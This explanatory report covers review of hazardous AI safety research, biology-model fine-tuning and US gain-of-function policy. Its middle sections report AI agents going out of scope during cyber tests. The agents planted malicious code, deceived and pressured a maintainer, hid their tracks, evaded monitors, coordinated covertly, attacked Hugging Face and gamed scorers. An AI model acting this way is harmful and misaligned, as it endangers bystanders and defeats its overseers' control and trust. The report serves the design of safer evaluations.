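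Expertise is becoming less of a barrier. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that once an attacker's own AI agent can do the engineering, tamper resistance mostly just increases the resources an attack requires. Lukosiute's weekend project supports this, though not conclusively. She was already an AI engineer, there was no comparison group, and another team had already published code for fine-tuning Evo 2. For gpt-oss, OpenAI also used its best internal training methods, which an outsider could not copy in a weekend. A reviewer should probably still give expertise some weight as a barrier for a large model, but very little for a small one with published instructions.

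The secrecy of the data can outweigh both. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, cost around $1 million to train at 2021 prices. The public database it learned from represents about $12 billion of laboratory work. If a team fine-tunes a public model on unpublished experiments, an attacker without the data could not make the same model, even with unlimited computing. Publishing the weights then reveals some of what the experiments found, even if the data stay secret. Restricting access to hazardous datasets, as some biologists propose, would achieve little if people could freely share models trained on them.

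The evidence on whether such restrictions would work is fairly encouraging. Maiwald and colleagues' models became good at a family of viruses only with data from that family. But Wei and colleagues found that Evo 2 quickly generalised between closely related species, so restricting data on one species would not help if data on its nearest relatives stayed public.

| What an attacker would need to make the same fine-tune | Example | Hazard level if a team publishes the weights |
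|---|---|---|
| Less than $1,000, public data and a coding agent | Evo 2 with viral genomes restored | Low, while better tools are free |
| Millions of dollars and expert staff | gpt-oss trained to its worst case | High in August 2025, probably low now |
| Data that only the team has | A public model trained on unpublished experiments with dangerous viruses | High |

The dataset and code used to fine-tune a model are sometimes more worth protecting than the weights. A fine-tuned Evo 2 will be obsolete when a better genome model comes out, but a clean dataset and working code could be used on the new model the same day. Black and colleagues therefore had a better reason to withhold their data and code than the modest score of 0.59 suggests. Their precaution failed because the data were public and an agent could collect them, which is a reason to check whether information can be kept secret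 before relying on its secrecy.

The short-cut argument does not apply to a test that a developer runs before release, as OpenAI did, because nobody outside the company has the original weights yet. If the test goes badly and the company decides against release, it still holds the most dangerous version of a model that attackers cannot get in any form. The test is most useful when it finds serious danger, which is also when the version it produces is most hazardous, so the reviewer should settle in advance what will happen to that version.

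None of this is a reason to skip the tests. Righetti and colleagues cite a finding that developers tested for biosecurity risks in fewer than 2.5% of releases of biological models. Aharony (2026) calls for many more such experiments in *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, with harmless biological stand-ins where possible and restricted publication, but accepts that some questions may not be worth answering. A reviewer can also limit how far a team trains the model. If the test is meant to inform a release decision, the team can stop once the fine-tuned model crosses the threshold that would rule out release, because further training would make the model more dangerous without changing the decision.

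## Red-team agents and tests with access to the real world

A red-team agent can do harm while the study is still running, whereas a dangerous fine-tuned model usually has to leave the laboratory first. An agent with a network connection can attack an outsider's computer within hours, and the team may not find out for days. Deleting the model afterwards does not undo the damage.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI all disclosed that agents had acted against real outsiders during tests. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, pointed out in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the agents had reached the outside world in different ways. OpenAI's agents escaped containment. Anthropic and Meta had connected their tests to the internet by mistake, and AISI had done so on purpose.

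### Cyber ranges, open connections and missing filters

Evaluators often measure hacking skill on a cyber range, a simulated network built to resemble a real organisation's. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the usual exercise. An agent works alone over many steps on a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data called a flag, which it submits as proof that it got through. A range tests whether an agent can complete a long attack, which separate questions about hacking cannot test. The evaluators own the machines that the agent attacks.

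Models soon beat these ranges. In May 2026, a version of Mythos Preview completed an AISI range called The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in three of ten (ARY News, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). By the start of December, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest range AISI has built (Kovacs, 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*). Evaluators therefore keep needing harder ranges, and a very hard task gives an agent more reason to look for a way round it.

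A range does not strictly need internet access, but AISI allowed it because a capable human attacker would have it and because the agents needed to download tools.

AISI also ran the models without the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking requests, so that the filters would not hide the models' skill. The developers allowed this because AISI is a trusted testing partner.

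Both choices were common practice and make sense for elicitation, but each removed a barrier between the agent and the public. The remaining barriers were the model's training and whoever was watching the run.

### The AISI incident of July 2026

AISI was comparing a new range with an existing one. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten of those runs an agent went beyond the intended scope of the test and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number of Mythos 5 runs affected, which completes the breakdown:

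| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub. The agent researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name.

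Agents also sent real people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. They hid instructions where other AI systems might read them. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and directions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. Later that day it cut off all its users' access to the models and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*. The unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July, however, so agents had been approaching strangers for up to three days without anyone at AISI knowing.

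AISI found several contributing causes. The agents were persistent and resorted to deception while trying to finish the task, though nobody had told them to. The task was hard, and in a number of runs AISI had also misconfigured the prompt, which led the agent to wrongly conclude that no solution existed within the intended scope. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone because this had seemed unnecessary for models with alignment training. Nobody was monitoring the runs live with purpose-built tools, and the alert came afterward from general security monitoring.

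Faulty prompts do not fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI admits that it had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It had some reason to revisit it, because on 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, it had published a finding that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating on a test is much less serious than harassing a programmer, but it shows that models were already ignoring the intended way to solve tasks.

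The attempts failed mainly because of people outside AISI. A maintainer spotted the malicious code and rejected it, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though some actions had limited effects. It concedes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

As AISI stresses, no model escaped its sandbox, and no agent tried to break out or attack AISI's own systems. A break-out would have meant that the isolation itself was weak. The lack of one is less reassuring for the maintainer, because the sandbox protected AISI from the agents, while AISI had left open the connection through which they reached others.

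### The pause and the October resumption

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users they had approached. It also searched about 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

On 1 October, in AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute announced that it could resume most of its evaluation activity. It had made the three changes it promised in August:

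- It restricts internet access more tightly. Its other evaluations already had fine-grained network controls, and the cyber ranges had been the exception. Evaluators now have to justify internet access each time.
- It monitors evaluations as they run, so that it can flag or block an action before it does harm.
- It reassesses the design of each evaluation on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and checks that the agent can solve the task by the intended route.

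The last change takes little effort and is easy to overlook. In an ordinary benchmark, a broken task only produces a meaningless score, but it gives a persistent agent with an open network connection a reason to go outside the test environment.

Live monitoring is harder to get right. Anthropic tested its monitors on the incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. A monitor that read the model's reasoning after the run would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted this. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions during the run, reliably caught such behaviour. A reviewer should therefore ask what the monitor looks at, because an agent's explanation of why an action is harmless is poor evidence that it is.

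Searching old records is no substitute either. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed a set from runs that also had internet access. In August, Anthropic found its fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a real target seven months earlier.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI had intended to contain its agents. Its researchers gave their account at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, summarised it in its newsletter. The problem seems to have begun in May, when researchers failed to give a model a file it needed for a test and the model tried to ask other models whether they had it. Agents in separate hacking tests were soon leaving each other messages and helping each other, and nobody at OpenAI noticed.

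Some of the agents obtained administrator rights on internal systems. On 4 July, their changes to one system caused an outage, which is how OpenAI found out. The company withdrew the rights, repaired the system, removed the message board and continued training the models. Within days, agents had built another board using a different method.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices with access to more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts.

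OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks an agent to attack a program through a particular flaw. The benchmark's creators had not realised that some tasks were impossible because the flaw could not be used for the attack. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They discovered each other through a shared internal service for installing software, and on the evening of 8 July one of them set up the main board. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours.

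About 1,200 agents eventually took part. They divided up the work, and one agent assigned jobs to hundreds of others. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. On 11 July, agents began attacking Hugging Face, and about 700 joined in. Some of them had recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment. Most of the activity died down on 12 July, when many of the runs ended. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*.

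Accounts differ on why the agents attacked another company. According to the newsletter's summary of OpenAI's talk, they were stealing the answers to a test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags, but they thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have handed in the flags without the attack.

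The second account is probably better because it rests on the agents' own messages. But Wijk and colleagues left out the earlier events and OpenAI's planned repairs, and they had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, for much of the reading. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had also tampered with the record by disguising what it did, though only on a small scale.

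Cotra added in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that the agents kept coordinating after they had found the answers. A team therefore cannot count on agents to stop coordinating once they have what they need to pass.

OpenAI responded by increasing its monitoring of internal agents, tightening security and slowing its research. It also paused internal uses of its Astra model that did not meet stricter security standards.

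### How likely another event would be

A reviewer who has to approve a further batch of runs will want a number. Nine of AISI's 43 Mythos 5 runs went out of scope, or about 21%. If each run has the same chance *p* of going wrong, and no run affects another, the chance of at least one event in *n* runs is:

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The term (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the chance that every run stays in scope. With *p* = 9/43 and 20 more runs, it is 0.791²⁰, or about 0.009, so the chance that at least one run leaves scope is about 99%.

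The small sample alone makes little difference. A standard 95% confidence interval for nine out of 43 is about 11% to 35%, and even at 11%, the chance of at least one occurrence in 20 runs is about 90%.

The assumption that runs do not affect one another is a bigger problem. AISI reports that the 19 actions came mostly from one sustained line of activity, and that later agents used accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left. Some of the nine runs may have gone wrong only because another had already done so. The table shows what would follow if fewer of them had started independently. Its second and third rows are illustrations, not estimates.

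| Independent starts among the 43 runs | Chance of a start per run | Chance of at least one event in 20 more runs |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20.9% | 99% |
| 3 | 7.0% | 76% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 38% |

Clustering makes a batch with no bad runs more likely, but it also makes the other batches contain more bad runs. The expected number of bad runs in 20 is about four in every row, but in the last row nearly all of them occur in the same batches.

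Runs that have no contact with each other can also fail together because they share a faulty task. In one of Anthropic's incidents, four runs of the same evaluation with Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to have the same name as the exercise's fictional target. Counting these as four independent failures would exaggerate how often the model fails this way. Similarly, if AISI's faulty prompts caused many of the nine bad runs, the rate with repaired prompts would be below 21%, though the totals do not show how far below.

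The Hugging Face incident is the extreme case. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000 agents, fewer than 4% of them joined the attack, but about 58% of the roughly 1,200 that used the message board did. Whether an agent joined depended on whether it had found the others, and a rate per run does not show this. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* concludes more generally that misbehaviour may be correlated across copies of a model, and that agents which are safe alone may not be safe as a group.

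The 21% figure also comes from one model in one setting. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. By contrast, Anthropic's first search found six bad runs among its 141,000 transcripts, about one in 23,500. Newer models do not always behave better. AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

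A clean record is weak evidence too, so a team that has run a pilot ten times without trouble has learned very little about the next hundred runs. The five other models in AISI's tests took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs. Even if all five shared the same underlying rate and the runs were independent, that rate could be as high as about 7%, which would give roughly a three-in-four chance of at least one unsanctioned action over 20 runs.

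So the 99% should not go on a review form as a forecast, but it is still a good reason to plan as though an event will happen. Because of the clustering, it is sensible to stop all runs as soon as any agent takes an out-of-scope action, and to prevent agents from leaving anything that later ones can find. AISI could wipe its own machines between runs, but it could not delete messages that an agent had posted on a public website.

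### Rating a study that trained nothing

By the five questions, AISI's study was a high hazard before the first run. On many review forms it would have counted as observation, because AISI did not train a model or publish any weights and intended to produce a set of scores.

The study tested models with their filters off, a form of safeguard removal, and gave them tools and an internet connection. These versions of the models were not commercially available, and the free models of the time were several months behind closed ones at hacking, so the capability was well above the baseline. The agents could also act on live systems, which puts the study in the bottom right-hand corner of the hazard table. The same models with the same filters off would have rated moderate on a sealed network. An agent no better than free ones would also rate moderate if it could act on live systems, because the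 people it attacks have not agreed to take part.

OpenAI's tests are harder to classify because the agents were less isolated than planned. OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from each other and from the internet, and a reviewer who relied on that plan would have rated the tests moderate. But the agents shared a service for installing software and found one another through it. Counting that service as some network access would have raised the rating to high. A form should therefore list every service the agent can reach, including those that nobody thinks of as a connection.

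This complicates an obvious remedy for AISI's problem, which is to give agents their tools from a local store so that they don't need internet access. OpenAI had roughly that arrangement. It would be safer if each run had its own copy of the store and could not see what other runs were doing.

Sandboxes can also leak information. AISI reported in April that an open-source agent inside one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, reconstructed a timeline of some of its research and inferred who a human operator was. This harmed no one, but AISI's initial countermeasures did not prevent it.

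### Whether finding such behaviour is the purpose of testing

AISI says the July behaviour is exactly what it exists to uncover in controlled evaluations, before developers deploy more capable models widely. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" in Scientific American, though he thought AISI should have had purpose-built monitoring from the start. This defence has considerable merit. Before July, deception this severe against a real person, by an agent nobody had told to deceive, had been largely theoretical. AISI also published its findings, so other evaluators could learn from them.

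But AISI was comparing two ranges, not looking for this behaviour, and it learned what the agents were doing because its security team noticed strange traffic. A study designed to find out whether agents attack bystanders would have monitored for attacks and not used real bystanders. "You just don't test without monitoring," Martin said. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute objected to talk of AI "going rogue" because it can obscure the human decisions that gave hacking agents their tools and access. On that view, the incident was a finding about laboratories as well as models, and AISI's own list of causes supports this.

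AISI later ran the safer kind of study itself. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) resumed the worst run from just before the malicious submission. A simulator with no internet access responded to all the agent's actions. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary of earlier work that the agent relied on, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

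When asked directly, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but then attacked anyway when it resumed the task. Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently did the same. Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them. AISI learned far more about the behaviour from these simulations than from the original incident, without putting any outsider at risk.

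The best argument for giving test agents access to the real world is that models increasingly recognise simulations. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded GPT-6 Astra from their replay because they couldn't trust results from a model so aware that its surroundings were simulated. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replay, but this may be partly because it suspected an alignment test. As models improve, good behaviour in a simulation will become weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

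Simulations can still reveal a dangerous agent, though they are less able to show that an agent is safe. A model that attacks while writing that nothing is real might do the same on the real internet, as Mythos 5 did. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such results as important evidence.

Some questions may need a more realistic setting, but a team could provide one without exposing strangers to the agent. It could set up a working software project, staffed by people who have agreed to be targets, and give the agent access only to that project. This would cost more than giving the agent open internet access. AISI (2026) now holds that evaluation environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, and a test that depends on an unpaid maintainer noticing the attack does not meet that standard.

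## How biosafety review works and how far the comparison holds

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) introduced its guidelines on genetic engineering nearly 50 years ago, according to its *Request for Comment* (2026). People who propose rules for hazardous AI research often borrow from the system that grew out of those guidelines. The government rewrote that system's rules for the riskiest experiments in July 2026, after two decades of argument over which experiments they should cover.

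### One experiment under review

Suppose a university virologist wants to alter a bird flu virus to learn which mutations make it resistant to a new antiviral drug. Doctors would like to know this before they rely on the drug, but the experiment might produce a virus the drug cannot treat.

Under the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), review begins with the investigators who apply for federal money. They must decide whether their own project is, or might be, dangerous gain-of-function research, and put the answer in writing. If it might be, they write an initial risk-benefit analysis with their university's institutional review entity, a panel of at least five members who must have relevant expertise and no conflict of interest.

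A second panel, the institutional biosafety committee, reviews laboratory safety. Universities that take NIH money for genetic engineering must have one, and it must approve the safety arrangements before the work starts. According to *High Risk Research* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, committees at federal agencies check that the researcher has chosen the right containment level and that the facilities, working practices and training match it. UMass Dartmouth's *IBC Review Procedures* also tell reviewers to ask for a replacement if they lack the expertise to judge a project.

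There are four containment levels, which a federal handbook describes:

| Level | Typical agents | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill | Hand-washing and an ordinary laboratory bench |
| 2 | Agents that cause moderate disease, such as seasonal flu | Restricted access, protective clothing, ventilated cabinets for work that could release droplets |
| 3 | Agents that can cause serious or fatal disease when people inhale them, such as tuberculosis | Two sets of doors, air that flows inward, all open handling inside cabinets |
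| 4 | Life-threatening agents, often with no vaccine or treatment, such as Marburg virus | An isolated laboratory, with sealed cabinets or full-body suits that have their own air supply |

Researchers normally study dangerous bird flu at biosafety level 3 with extra precautions. Batalis (2024) points out in *Anticipating Biological Risk* that the handbook itself is guidance, not regulation.

The most dangerous strains of bird flu are also on the legal list of select agents, which contains more than 80 pathogens and toxins. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023) describes the Federal Select Agent Program, which requires any laboratory that holds a select agent to register. The FBI checks the backgrounds of the people involved, and inspectors visit before registration, every three years afterwards, and at least once in between, often unannounced. The laboratory must check its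 inventory and have plans for security, safety and accidents. It needs separate permission for some experiments, including those that give a select agent a drug resistance it is not known to acquire naturally, if this could make the disease harder to control.

The funding agency then checks the virologist's written answer. If it is considering funding the project, it asks for a full risk-benefit assessment and a plan for reducing the risks, and passes both to a new, independent, government-wide review body. Its members include experts in microbiology, medicine, cybersecurity, ethics and law enforcement. The body should make a recommendation within 90 days where practicable, and the agency makes the decision.

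After approval, the university's panel must evaluate the project at least once a year. If the work turns out to meet the definition of dangerous research, the virologist must stop immediately and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours.

The virologist would probably have to wait for now. In July, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept all potentially dangerous gain-of-function work on hold until NIH set its own requirements. The policy gave funding agencies until mid-November to issue guidance.

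If the virologist instead grew an unaltered virus with the drug and watched for resistance, the current NIH guidelines would not require biosafety committee review, because they cover only research with engineered or synthetic genetic material. Some universities have their committees review such work anyway. In August 2026, NIH proposed extending the rules to unaltered agents that cause human disease (NIH, 2026).

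### From seven experiments to a funding ban

In 2001 researchers altered mousepox, a relative of smallpox, and produced a strain that could overcome vaccination. This raised the fear that somebody could do the same to smallpox. In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council named seven "experiments of concern" that it thought deserved review. These were experiments that would:

- make a vaccine ineffective;
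- make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs;
- make a microbe more harmful;
- help it spread;
- let it infect new hosts;
- help it evade detection;
- turn it into a weapon.

The committee listed effects and did not limit them to particular microbes.

The dispute that produced binding policies began in 2011, when two teams announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets, whose respiratory systems resemble those of people. In nature, H5N1 occasionally infects people but does not spread efficiently between them. Supporters thought the studies showed which mutations to watch for in wild viruses. Opponents of such research argued that an accident or deliberate misuse could affect the public worldwide, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*. A federal advisory board asked the journals to leave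 out details but later changed its mind, and both papers appeared in 2012. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that bird flu researchers had meanwhile voluntarily stopped such work until January 2013.

Federal policies of 2012 and 2014 set up reviews of "dual-use research of concern", meaning work whose results someone could misapply to cause serious harm. The policies covered only certain kinds of experiment on 15 listed agents and toxins. In late 2014 the government paused funding for research expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. From 2017, it required department-level review of proposals to enhance potential pandemic pathogens.

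A 2024 policy combined the two systems. It would have sent more studies to special review, although Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) noted that it was narrower than an earlier proposal. Universities prepared for it to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The replacement took more than 14 months, and in the meantime NIH suspended funding for the affected projects. Kuiken (2025) noted that the older policies were still in force.

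### The policy of July 2026

The new policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. A project falls under the ban if it meets two conditions. It must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, and it must be capable of causing significant harm to society, for example to public health, farming or national security. The outcomes are:

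1. making a biological agent more harmful;
2. weakening a useful immune response or a vaccine's protection against it;
3. making it resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. creating or restoring an extinct or eradicated agent.

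Most of these effects were on the 2004 list. The important change since 2012 is that any biological agent can now qualify, which the policy describes as a move from lists to risk.

"Potential" dangerous gain-of-function research is work that could lead to one of the same outcomes. The government may fund it if the independent body finds that it does not meet the full definition. The plan for reducing risk must therefore change the experiment so that nobody does the banned work, rather than only improve containment.

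An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. The same penalties can apply if it fails to recognise and report unexpected dangerous results. Research contracts and grants must make compliance "material" to the government's decision to pay. That wording comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue over money obtained by false statements. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the projects whose investigators answered "no".

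The policy covers little AI work. It applies when a proposal includes plans to make a computer-designed organism. Otherwise researchers may build models and software, and even use them to design new biological agents, unless a listed foreign country, institution or person of concern is involved. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor AI in biology. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* contrasted this limited step with a June letter in which AI executives, among others, asked for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders.

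A team that restored viral knowledge to the DNA model Evo 2 would therefore fall outside the ban. This is hard to reconcile with another part of the policy, which counts hazardous information among the possible harms to society, because a design could be hazardous information before anyone plans to make the organism.

### How well the reviews work

The clearest figures come from the Select Agent Program. Anderson-Samways and Acharya report that between 2014 and 2021 laboratories submitted 113 requests for experiments that might need special permission. Officials decided that 20 of them needed it, and refused eight of those because they could have compromised disease control. The other 93 requests suggest that laboratories ask when they are unsure, which is what a regulator would want. From 2003 to 2016 the programme also suspended or revoked ten registrations, out of about 300 in force at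 the end of that period.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya also interviewed three former officials of the agency that helps run the programme. All three considered registration effective, but their opinion is weaker evidence because two of them had been inspectors for the programme. One of the three, who now works at a high-containment laboratory, said that a researcher there faced a year's wait to register.

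Biosafety committees are harder to assess because they differ so much. A national survey, *The Evolving Landscape of Institutional Biosafety Committees and Biosafety Programs*, reported "vast differences" among them and attributed these to differences between the institutions they serve. Much of their work is mundane. At a meeting in March 2026, the committee of Main Line Health (2026) noticed that a low-risk protocol gave bleach concentrations of 1% in one place and 8% in another, when standard practice was 10%. Noticing this was useful because a weak disinfectant can cause an accident. It required careful reading and some laboratory experience, but not the ability to predict what an altered virus would do.

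Review of the riskiest work has been rare. From 2018 to July 2025, NIH referred four projects for department-level review. As a result, researchers changed three to make them acceptable, and the fourth received no funding. Outsiders cannot tell whether four was the right number. NIH supported about 200 to 300 projects a year involving the agents covered by the dual-use policies, but most probably had nothing to do with enhancing a pandemic pathogen. GAO criticised the health department for not publishing enough about its reviews. In 2023 it had also recommended standard terms to help officials identify the relevant projects consistently, but the department had not adopted them by December 2025.

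NIH has asked universities for more openness than the department has shown. Its *Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting Minutes Template and Points to Consider* (2025) tells committees to keep minutes that show the public they are doing their job, and NIH has expected universities to post the minutes online since June 2025.

Privately funded research is the largest gap. The Select Agent Program applies to research whoever funds it, but the other main federal controls depend on federal funding. In 2022, Boston University said that the rules on risky pathogens did not cover its much-criticised study of an altered COVID-19 virus because the government had not funded it (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*). Under the new policy, a university that takes federal life-science money must report such privately funded work once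 a year, but the funding ban does not apply to that work. The government only "strongly encourages" institutions with no federal money to set up similar oversight, and warns that failing to do so may affect their future eligibility. ABSA International (2026), an association of biosafety professionals, wants one framework for assessing risk regardless of who funds the work.

None of this shows how many accidents the reviews have prevented. In the literature it examined, GAO found no outbreak or illness that had definitely resulted from gain-of-function research of concern. Of the eight experts it interviewed, one was convinced that such research caused the COVID-19 pandemic, and another thought a laboratory accident was possible.

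### The dispute over broad definitions

Many virologists think the new definition covers too much. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) objected that the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research is ambiguous, that the penalties are high, and that the ban will make the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Reardon (2026) reports in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy was meant to discourage infectious disease research in general.

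The bird flu experiment shows what ASM means. The virologist wants to find mutations that cause drug resistance, which is a listed outcome. The ban then applies if the experiment could cause significant harm to society. According to a footnote, reviewers should weigh that harm against the benefit for new medicines. If a project does not aim at a listed outcome, the ban depends on whether the risk of reaching one is "substantial". A lower risk can still bring the project under review if experts would consider it "non-trivial". The policy gives no examples of where a non-trivial risk becomes substantial, so a careful investigator could easily misjudge it and could lose federal funding for five years.

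The policy shows other signs of hasty drafting. CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, noticed that one passage requires a review panel only at institutions with potentially dangerous projects, while another requires one at every institution with federal life-science funding. The policy also lists the deadline for agencies to issue guidance as 120 days in one place and 180 in another.

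In reply to the complaint about breadth, supporters of tighter rules rightly point out that a list of known pathogens cannot include one that nobody has made yet, and that engineered pathogens might be the most dangerous of all. Anderson-Samways and Acharya consider this gap the main weakness of the Select Agent Program. They prefer Canada's system, which licenses work on new engineered pathogens as well as listed ones and requires a risk assessment for each.

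Critics of gain-of-function research also doubt that a ban would prevent many benefits. According to some of the literature GAO reviewed, altering bird flu and bat coronaviruses had not directly led to any approved vaccine or drug. One expert told GAO that manufacturers develop treatments for threats found in nature, and that a mutation made in a laboratory may never appear there. GAO's experts were split four to four on whether such research had helped produce vaccines and treatments.

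But the reply addresses only breadth, and vagueness is a separate problem. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for stricter control, told Reardon that officials could implement the policy too permissively or too restrictively. He gave the 2024 policy an A minus in Zimmer and Mueller (2024) and praised it for being clearer and more specific than the old guidance. Rules can cover any pathogen and still include worked examples of what does and doesn't count. Rules for AI research should include such examples from the start, because "substantially more capable" would cause the same arguments as "substantial risk".

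### Copying and containment

Viruses and AI models can both multiply from a single copy. An escaped virus can pass from person to person without anyone's help, while a stolen model usually spreads because people choose to copy and run it, which takes suitable hardware. But people can sometimes stop an outbreak, whereas nobody can delete every copy of model weights that thousands of strangers have downloaded. When H5N1 infected people in Hong Kong in 1997, the authorities killed all the poultry in the markets and chicken farms, and the virus spread no further.

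The inventory checks that select-agent laboratories carry out would also miss most thefts of a model, because a stolen vial is missing from the freezer but a copied file is still in place. AI laboratories can adopt the principle of knowing who has had access to dangerous material, but they have to apply it by limiting and recording access to the weights.

The four containment levels are a useful precedent for AI in one respect. Before starting work, biologists choose a level based on what they know about the agent, and under the current NIH guidelines a committee cannot lower it without NIH's approval. A similar rule for AI would base the default precautions on the most capable model in the project and require an outside reviewer to approve any relaxation. AISI would then have needed permission again before giving stronger models the open internet access it had accepted for earlier ones.

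The precautions transfer less well. A virus escapes passively, through a torn glove, a faulty seal or an infected worker, whereas AI agents sometimes look for the weakest point, as when OpenAI's agents found one another through a service for installing software. A fixed list of barriers therefore gives less assurance for an agent than for a virus, and the laboratory also needs to monitor what the agent is doing. But an AI team has the advantage that it can often disconnect the system completely and still run the experiment.

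Biologists also use harmless stand-ins, such as viruses that cannot reproduce. NIH's draft would let one or a few committee members approve certain low-risk classes of work on behalf of the whole committee, including some experiments with these viruses. This approach carries over easily to AI safety research. A small model trained to repeat a rude phrase does not need full committee review, and reviewing it that way would leave less time for projects that do.

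### Noticing and reporting accidents

Infections can make people ill, so a laboratory may learn of an accident even if nobody saw it happen. But symptoms take time to appear, and it can be difficult to establish where an infection came from. Experts still disagree about the origin of COVID-19, for example, despite years of worldwide attention.

AI laboratories can keep much better evidence than biology laboratories. They can record everything an agent writes and every command it runs, and search the records months later, as Anthropic did, though such a search can be incomplete. Theft is harder to detect, because a copied model leaves no signs in the laboratory it came from and the thief may use it secretly for months.

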